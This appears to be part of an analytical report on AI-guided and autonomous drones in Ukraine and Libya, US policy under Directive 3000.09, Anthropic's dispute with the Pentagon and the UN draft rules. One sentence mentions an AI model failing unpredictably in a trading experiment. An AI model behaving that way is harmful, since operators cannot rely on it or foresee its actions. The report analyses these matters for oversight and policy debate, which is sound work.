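| Remotely piloted | The target and the path to it | How to keep the drone stable | Under a second |
| Sent to coordinates | The place | How to get there | Minutes to hours |
| Target lock | One object in the camera picture | How to follow and hit it | Seconds to about a minute |
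| Area search | A type of target and where to look | Which object to hit, and when | Minutes to hours |

With a target lock, the pilot flies the drone close enough to see the target, marks it on the screen and lets the software complete the attack. Armies often call this "last-mile" guidance. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the software in the Russian Molniya drone follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not classify it. The pilot's judgement is therefore the only check that the object is a military vehicle.

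Some software also suggests targets. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Мартищенко quotes a Ukrainian user who says the AI can put a box around a target a kilometre away that the pilot can't see. A pilot who accepts the suggested target is formally in the loop but, much like the Patriot crews of 2003, has no independent view of it.

A person's decision to attack can also become outdated before the drone arrives. A drone flying at 25 metres a second that locks on from a kilometre away takes 40 seconds to arrive, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. The pilot can turn the drone away if the link still works. An area-search drone may find its target half an hour after launch, and the people who sent it never see what it has found.

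### Target lock is now ordinary equipment

Axe reports that Ukraine began putting AI guidance on short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and extended it in 2026 to fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. An analyst from Ukraine's 413th drone regiment says these drones can complete an attack after jamming cuts their radio link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). According to Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), pilots still flew by hand until the final stretch. Valle thought full autonomy might be technically possible but that armies would hardly want it.

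Russia's closest equivalent is the Molniya, which volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet. All the Molniyas in mass production have basic AI functions, so target lock is no longer limited to a few advanced weapons.

Manufacturers have often claimed more autonomy than the evidence supports. Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, reported that its drones had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that the software could steer the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, had promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used them in combat. Frontliner's *How Russia’s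 approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes a newer Russian drone, the Geran-4, as able to find and strike targets on its own, a claim that needs the same scrutiny.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The best evidence before 2026 concerns a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians examined captured V2Us and found a camera and a computer able to run image-recognition software. Those captured in October and November 2025 had no radio or modem, so nobody could have steered them after launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

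In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS's study treats this as independent target selection. But V2Us captured in June and July still carried mobile-phone modems, so an operator may have been able to redirect the drones in May.

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

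Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out why investigators think the drones were autonomous. The drones had no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Their small computers held pictures of the terrain, which the software could use to navigate. Officials also said they had read the code and found the kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

The recognition code is the most important evidence because only it shows that the software chose what to hit. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna, and it could use a camera and computer purely for navigation. However, the people who have described the code work for or with one side in the war. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and the computers' maker confirmed the model, but that does not establish what software was running. The Ukrainian account is probably right, because the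 V2U shows that Russia had already built such a system, but an independent examination of the code would make the account much stronger.

Even on that account, the deaths were only partly due to the drone. A person had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone then failed to reach whatever target its software had selected.

Ukraine has tested drones of this kind too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said its forces were trying out AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

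Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially does not field such weapons. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers for a study published in March 2025 and found no system that could find, select and attack a target by itself. CSIS could have missed a small secret test, but so far the only source for the claim is Kokhanovskyy, who has a stake in the technology.

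Target selection by machine therefore appears to have been rare compared with target lock as of late 2026, but that may change. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many accounts date the first autonomous attack on people to Libya in 2020, relying on UN (2021), a report by the experts who monitored the arms embargo on Libya for the Security Council. In spring 2020, the Tripoli government's forces drove back troops led by the commander Khalifa Haftar. The experts wrote that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, a small exploding multirotor, hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. They added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link, "in effect, a true 'fire,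 forget and find' capability".

The experts' account does not establish that a machine chose to attack a person. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and the Tripoli government also had large remotely piloted drones. The experts described how the Kargu-2 was programmed to work, but not the mode in which anyone used it. A drone with a target lock can also attack without a data link. Their account of the campaign gives no date or place for a Kargu-2 attack and identifies no victim. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's air-defence systems.

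The experts were investigating who had broken the embargo, so they needed to prove that Turkey had supplied the weapon, but they had less reason to find out how it selected targets. They based their account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published articles and social media. STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, had advertised an autonomous mode. After the report, its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though by then STM had an obvious reason to say so. A flight log or a recovered drone might have shown whether the drone had selected its own targets, but nobody has published evidence from either.

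The same report lists wreckage in Libya that the experts thought was probably from a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone. The Harpy is a clearer example of a weapon that finds its own target, though it targets equipment.

### Hit rates and numbers

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study. According to The Decoder, it found that software guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so Ukrainian units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

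If each drone has a 15% chance of hitting a target and the results are independent, a unit needs 15 drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit. If each has a 75% chance, the unit needs two. In practice the results are not independent, since a jammer that stops the first piloted drone will probably stop the next one. Software guidance should therefore help most where jamming is heavy and much less where there is none.

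The figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the software. Jajcay counted his team's piloted sorties and reported that 43% hit the intended target, well above CSIS's baseline. The comparison is rough, because his team declined some missions in poor conditions. A Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on vehicles moving over rough ground. Nobody has published a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

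Ukraine claims 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, according to Army Technology (2026), but this figure covers drones of every kind, and there is no reliable count of those that used AI. Ukrainian units earn points for kills, which gives them a reason to claim as many as they can. They have to submit video to earn the points, but a drone that has lost its link can't send video of its final approach.

A hit rate also measures only whether a drone struck its target. A drone that hits an ambulance counts as a success if a person or software marked the ambulance as a target.

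### How the software can choose wrongly

Recognition software compares the camera's images with patterns it learned from training images, so an enemy can fool it with decoys. Decoys also fool people. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of American rocket launchers. But a pilot who has seen a decoy can warn other pilots, while drones with the same software will keep mistaking it for a real target until someone retrains the software. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses decoys as a possible defence now that jamming is losing its effect.

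Civilian vehicles are a more serious problem because both armies use them. The picture at the top of Axe's article shows a Ukrainian drone about to hit a Russian van. However good the software is, it may not be able to tell from an image whether a van is carrying shells or bread. A person with a radio can sometimes find out from other sources.

The risk also depends heavily on where the drone searches. Suppose the software flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, and the drone attacks the first vehicle it flags.

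| Military share of the traffic | Military vehicles flagged per 1,000 | Civilian vehicles flagged per 1,000 | Chance that the target is civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a road at the front) | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 1% (a road near a city) | 9 | 20 | 69% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. Testing the drone on a military range, where nearly everything in view is a target, would provide little evidence of how it would perform near a city.

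Soldiers can also suddenly stop being lawful targets. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on anyone who is clearly surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators saw his gestures, dropped him a note and led him to their lines. To accept a surrender, a drone without a radio link would need software that recognises many forms of surrender, including some that are hard to see from above, and then calls off the attack. No published account of the V2U or the Zaporizhzhia drones describes such a function.

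Surroundings also change. Snow can hide a vehicle's outline, and shelling can destroy the landmarks a drone uses to navigate. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had learned to track objects in virtual reality, which leaves out much of the clutter of a real street. Kronshtadt sells a system that retrains recognition software on a unit's own recent footage, which suggests that the original training does not stay accurate.

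### Arguments for and against

The first military argument for autonomy is that fewer drones would be lost to jamming. The evidence for this is good, although the exact hit rates are doubtful. Fully autonomous drones would also protect pilots, who have become prime targets, but the published evidence includes no count of the lives saved. Target lock alone does not protect pilots, because someone still has to fly the drone most of the way.

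Supporters also argue that these weapons could spare civilians. Kramer reports that some experts think armies should be required to use AI in weapons, because an artillery shell falls without any check on what is below it. This comparison is fair when the alternative is unguided shelling, but in a piloted drone the software replaces a person who can already see the target.

Some claims about the technology's effect on the war are also too strong. Axe thinks longer-range AI-guided drones may prove decisive, but an analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's improved position more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery.

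The International Red Cross and human rights groups oppose AI weapons that work without a person in the loop. They object that such weapons would in effect leave robots to interpret the law, Kramer reports. An attacker must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and that advantage depends on plans and events that a camera can't show. Small Wars Journal adds that responsibility is harder to assign when the software developer, the manufacturer and the commander who launched the drone all contributed to the choice.

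However, human control does not guarantee restraint. The Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media reports in *Russia's Drone Operators Are Targeting Civilians on Purpose, UN Finds* that UN monitors found Russian pilots were deliberately attacking civilians with short-range drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, drew on statements by Ukrainian officials to compile a list of confirmed FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025, which it presents as a sample.

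These attacks weaken the claim that a person in the loop is enough to protect civilians, but they aren't a reason to remove that person. A commander willing to order such attacks can program a drone to make them, as the choice of a petrol station shows. Autonomy would also remove a pilot who might refuse and the video that has helped investigators show intent.

### Which limits outsiders can check

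Ukraine officially requires a person to select the target. Small Wars Journal also writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of target lock. Published accounts give only hints of the limits that users set on drones that search for targets.

| Limit | Where it appears | What could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| A person picks each target | Target-lock drones on both sides | Video saved at the pilot's station |
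| The software attacks only certain types of target | The Zaporizhzhia drones and the V2U | The code, if investigators recover it |
| The search covers a set area | The Zaporizhzhia drones flew to a particular petrol station | Stored mission settings and flight logs |
| The search ends after a set time | No clear report | Stored mission settings and flight logs |
| A person can call off the attack | Piloted and target-lock drones, while the link works | A working receiver on the drone |

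A drone's battery limits its flight but can still leave a large area open to attack. The electric V2U has an estimated range of up to 60 kilometres, so it could in principle strike anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres. Restricting it to a box two kilometres on each side would reduce that area to four square kilometres. A commander who knows what is inside a box that small can judge the risk to civilians much better, particularly if the drone must also end its mission after ten minutes.

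Limiting the types of target that a weapon may attack can still leave people at risk. Three people died in Zaporizhzhia even though the software there looked for tanks of gas. Such software might comply with proposals at the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

Wreckage can show that nobody could have controlled a drone after launch, but it rarely shows what instructions the drone had. Investigators could read the code from Zaporizhzhia only because Russia had not encrypted it. Armies have good reason to encrypt, since an enemy who learns what the software looks for can build better decoys. Armies could instead save each drone's target types, search area and time limit at the launch site before takeoff. That record would survive the explosion, and military investigators could compare it with where the drone struck without revealing it to the enemy. Outsiders would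 still have to trust the army to keep the record honestly.

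## United States policy on autonomous weapons and a supplier's refusal

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09, sets out the general rules for American drones. These rules are public, unlike the limits that Russia and Ukraine program into their drones. The directive allows weapons that fire without a human in the loop, although many people believe it bans them. Such weapons must be tested, and some also need approval by senior officials.

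In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company's products from its supply chain, and the two sides are still in dispute.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot or even to watch. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where to send a weapon and what it may attack.

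In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls that even inside the Pentagon, many people mistakenly thought it prohibited autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision added pages of procedure but no major new limits on developing such weapons, according to Breaking Defense.

The revision also left the central phrase unchanged. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around that phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. Flexible wording has one practical advantage, since Phalanx would be useless against a fast missile if a person had to approve every shot. But the phrase is as vague as the "positive human control" required for Patriot, and an official could use it to defend almost any arrangement.

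The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. It sets no maximum time or area, so officials have to judge what is reasonable for each weapon. The weapon's controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed that information.

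### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before the armed forces can field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it needs a new review.

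Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The largest group is *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but selecting a model of tank is not enough. Here is how the rules would probably apply to some typical weapons.

| Weapon | Reason | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with a target lock | The pilot selects the target | No |
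| Supervised Phalanx on a crewed ship | It defends people against sudden attack by missiles or aircraft | No |
| Supervised gun that protects a drone boat from other drones | It defends an uncrewed vessel against equipment | No |
| Automatic jammer used against drones | It does no physical damage and does not target people | No |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | The software selects the target | Yes |
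| Automatic gun that fires at people approaching a base | The software selects people | Yes |

Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt too when it defends a base against missiles. But the exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, and nobody intended to use Patriot against the Tornado it shot down in 2003. Intended use is a poor guide to the danger when software can mistake one kind of target for another. Exempting defensive weapons that must fire within seconds is reasonable, but those that work among friendly aircraft still deserve a senior review.

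### How much testing is enough

The directive still requires exempt weapons to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that changes to the software have not weakened critical safety features. Knight Capital skipped that kind of check when it moved Power Peg's counter. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data.

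The directive requires AI testing in general terms but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports, does not cover specific testing protocols. It also sets no pass mark. Developers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

The amount of testing a weapon needs depends heavily on the error rate officials will accept. If a weapon makes no wrongful attack in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Patriot wrongly destroyed one aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights in 2003. Showing that a new weapon does better than that would take more than 61,000 trials without an error.

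Few programs could stage so many realistic encounters, so most have to rely partly on simulation, which leaves out whatever its designers did not foresee. A major software update also makes earlier trials weaker evidence about the new version. This problem is worse for cheap drones, whose makers may update the software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming.

### Revisions and waivers since 2023

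In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and a new text could change any of the rules above.

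The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers" to its use. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It leaves open whether the senior reviews should stay. According to NOTUS, the order worried congressional Democrats, who suspect the administration of wanting to weaken safety procedures and human input.

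CSIS wants the update to treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This would close a gap, because one program might pick out possible targets, another rank them and a third assign drones to them, and a review of the drone alone would miss errors in the first two. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update of the existing terms.

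The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior reviews in "cases of urgent military need" if one of four top officials asks. This waiver does not cover testing or the rule on human judgment. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require the Pentagon to publish them, so the public cannot tell whether anyone has used one. But since the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of waivers.

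### Drone boats and a new command

The Pentagon's push to buy drones faster began before the latest order. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the plan to force earlier choices about which autonomous weapons to allow.

Some of the new equipment did badly in tests. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the month before. While staff tried to fix the software, a second drone boat ran into the stalled one, went over its deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier test, another drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain was thrown into the sea but rescued. Reuters attributed both accidents to a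 mix of software failures and human error.

Stopping is a sensible safe state for a boat only if other boats can detect it and steer clear. The towing accident suggests a simpler safeguard, a physical lock that keeps the engine from driving the boat while it is under tow. Two accidents are little evidence of how often the boats fail, and tests are meant to find such faults. Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed vehicles, so its testing rules would apply to a drone boat only if it carried weapons.

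Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. According to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January and wants the command to start operating by 1 October 2027.

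A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and integrate them across the forces. A single headquarters could make weapons safer if it collected fault reports from every service, since a bug the Navy finds may also be in an Army drone. The command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, which forbids combatant commanders from using an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way without specific approval.

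Hegseth has put similar pressure on approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a 5 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. Delay is a risk because drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. But officials who must explain every refusal but no approvals have a reason to approve too much. The Pentagon could correct this by also recording near misses and mistaken engagements by the weapons it approved. It still requires legal reviews.

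### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

Anthropic makes the Claude large language models. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted no such restrictions.

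| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon |
| January 2026 | Hegseth orders the department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
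| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| August | A judge in San Francisco finds one of two designations unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |

A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were arguing about who would have the final say, and neither publicly identified a planned weapon that Anthropic's terms would have stopped.

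The designation ended a contract and also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic called it arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

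The San Francisco ruling concerned a separate legal basis, so both decisions can stand. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. After the September ruling, Anthropic said that it disagreed and was considering further review. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves other contractors uncertain of their status.

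### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's published contract language allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack, so this restriction appears to add little to the directive.

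OpenAI also limited the Pentagon to models that run in the cloud, and this restriction may matter more. A drone whose radio link is jammed cannot reach a model in a data centre, so the model cannot choose the drone's target during the final approach. The model could still help choose targets before launch.

The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its system be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the system is not meant for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February.

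All three companies left the final decision to the government. The difference between their terms and Anthropic's would matter most if the Pentagon approved a fully autonomous weapon under its own rules. Anthropic's terms would still forbid using Claude in it, but the other companies' restrictions depend on department policy and would probably allow their models.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

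Amodei's main argument on weapons, made in a statement on 26 February, was that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

A developer sees failures in testing that a customer may never hear about, and makers of other dangerous equipment routinely set limits on its use. Language models can also fail in ways that are hard to predict, as one of Anthropic's models did in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment. But a later version handled the same test, so a blanket judgment about reliability can quickly go out of date. A developer may also know little about a particular weapon's sensors, targets or other safeguards.

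Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and the armed forces need to know that their equipment will work even in a war its supplier opposes. NSPM-11 has since turned this argument into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

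A supplier with a kill switch could shut down a malfunctioning model, but an enemy who gained access to the switch could shut down a working one. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that it had no such switch for models already running in the military's systems. The government can deal with this risk by controlling updates and keeping its own switch, whatever the contract says about permitted uses.

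The democratic argument is strong on who should decide military policy, but "lawful" is a looser limit than it may seem. No American statute generally requires a person to approve each lethal attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute alone does not establish this, because a department could insist on making the decision itself and still decide cautiously.

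A supplier's refusal is a limited safeguard because it covers only that company's product, and the Pentagon can buy another. The supplier's knowledge of its product's failures may be more useful than its veto. Before approving a weapon, Pentagon reviewers could require every AI supplier to disclose known failures, while still making the decision themselves.

### Bills in Congress

So far, Congress has mostly used legislation to require information from the Pentagon. Existing law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers and of changes to Directive 3000.09, and to report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

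The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on 10 June 2026, when it approved a defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rules stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, and largely follow a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The rules do not amount to a ban, and Liang reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules can take effect only if they survive negotiations with the House of Representatives and the bill becomes law.

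Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Senate referred it to the same committee. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

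A statute would be harder to weaken than a directive, since the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone. It would also be slower to correct, which is the objection Heath Tarbert raised to detailed rules for trading programs. Congress could reduce that problem by writing the senior reviews, the testing and the conditions for waivers into law and leaving technical standards to the Pentagon.

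## The United Nations draft rules on autonomous weapons

A law passed by Congress would bind only the United States, so limiting other countries' weapons would need an international agreement. Governments have been discussing one in Geneva since 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In September 2026 their experts agreed on draft rules. In November the governments gave the experts two more years to finish the text, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

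### Decisions by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Each type of weapon has its own protocol, which binds only the countries that accept it. In 1995 the convention's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies used them widely.

The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. This keeps the main military powers in the talks but makes it hard to agree on anything they dislike. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, found that several great powers consistently opposed new rules on autonomous weapons, while weaker states formed coalitions to gain influence. Together, these practices hindered the gradual exchange of concessions that consensus rules are supposed to encourage.

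A formal group of government experts began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft called the rolling text, which delegates revised during 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

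The group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, has no legal force of its own. Its official adoption date is 4 September 2026, but the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, and Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

### What changed after December

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 bans a few uses of autonomous weapons outright, including attacks on civilians and any use of a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate. These bans add little, because both are already illegal with any weapon. The ban most relevant to autonomous weapons covers those whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A commander would break it by using a drone without being able to tell what it might attack.

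Most of the practical limits are in lists of measures that states "should" take, and many of these changed before September. The chair explained several of the changes on 3 September, in the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A week later, France's delegate listed the remaining gaps at the preparatory meeting for November, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These two statements and Human Rights Watch's list of deletions show what happened to most of the limits.

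| Limit | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Limit them, and attack only "military objects" | The July draft dropped the restriction to military objects |
| Duration and area | Limit both | The chair's proposals in the last week referred to limits that users "can" set |
| Number of attacks | Limit it | The chair's proposals left it out |
| Changes to the mission | The machine should not significantly change its own mission parameters | Apparently lost in the final hours |
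| Stopping | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | No reported deletion |
| Testing | Test the weapon, including in realistic simulations | The July draft also required reliability and predictability, but the final text does not |
| Legal review | Review new weapons, and old ones after significant changes | Review of new weapons stayed, but not review of modified ones |
| Chain of command | Use the weapon under a responsible chain of command | Still in the draft on 3 September, with no reported deletion |
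| Manufacture and transfer | Refrain from both if the weapon cannot be lawful | The chair removed this on 3 September |

In the last change, the chair deleted a whole paragraph because the delegations, which were drafting by consensus, could not agree on its wording. Some rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, but "should" might have made existing duties look optional. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion but did not block it.

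Negotiators probably removed or badly weakened the limit on changes to a system's mission on the last night of the talks. At the start of that week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to keep assurances that only a person can change a system's targets and mission parameters. Türkiye's delegate was still referring to a paragraph on mission parameters on the last afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. A week later, France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements.

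A smaller change affects training. Under an earlier version, states would have had to ensure that people understand a weapon's abilities and likely effects. The chair considered this hard to guarantee and changed the wording so that states must ensure only that the abilities and effects "can be understood". A state might satisfy the new wording by providing a good manual, even if nobody reads it. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director could have understood the battery's firing mode but did not have it in mind when giving the order.

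Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria's delegate referred only to "a few delegations" that brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

### One drone mission under the draft

Suppose an army wants to destroy mobile missile launchers behind the front. Jamming is heavy, so it sends two exploding drones that choose their own targets. They may search a rural area of four by five kilometres for 30 minutes, and they destroy themselves harmlessly if they find nothing.

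| Choice | December 2025 draft | After September's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only missile launchers | Allowed, if the army can anticipate and limit the effects | Same |
| Also attack lorries that may carry shells | Doubtful, because a lorry is a military object only while it serves the army | Depends on existing law |
| Also attack soldiers on foot | Discouraged, because soldiers are not objects | Depends on existing law |
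| Keep searching after the radio link fails | Allowed, if the drones can disable or destroy themselves | Probably the same |
| Let the drones leave the area to follow a convoy | Discouraged, unless a person approves the change | Apparently depends on existing law |
| Load new recognition software that morning | Discouraged without a new legal review | Left for later talks |
| Launch without knowing what else is in the area | Barred | Barred |

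The draft rules ban only the last choice outright. The others depend on measures that states "should" take, and no version gives a maximum area or search time.

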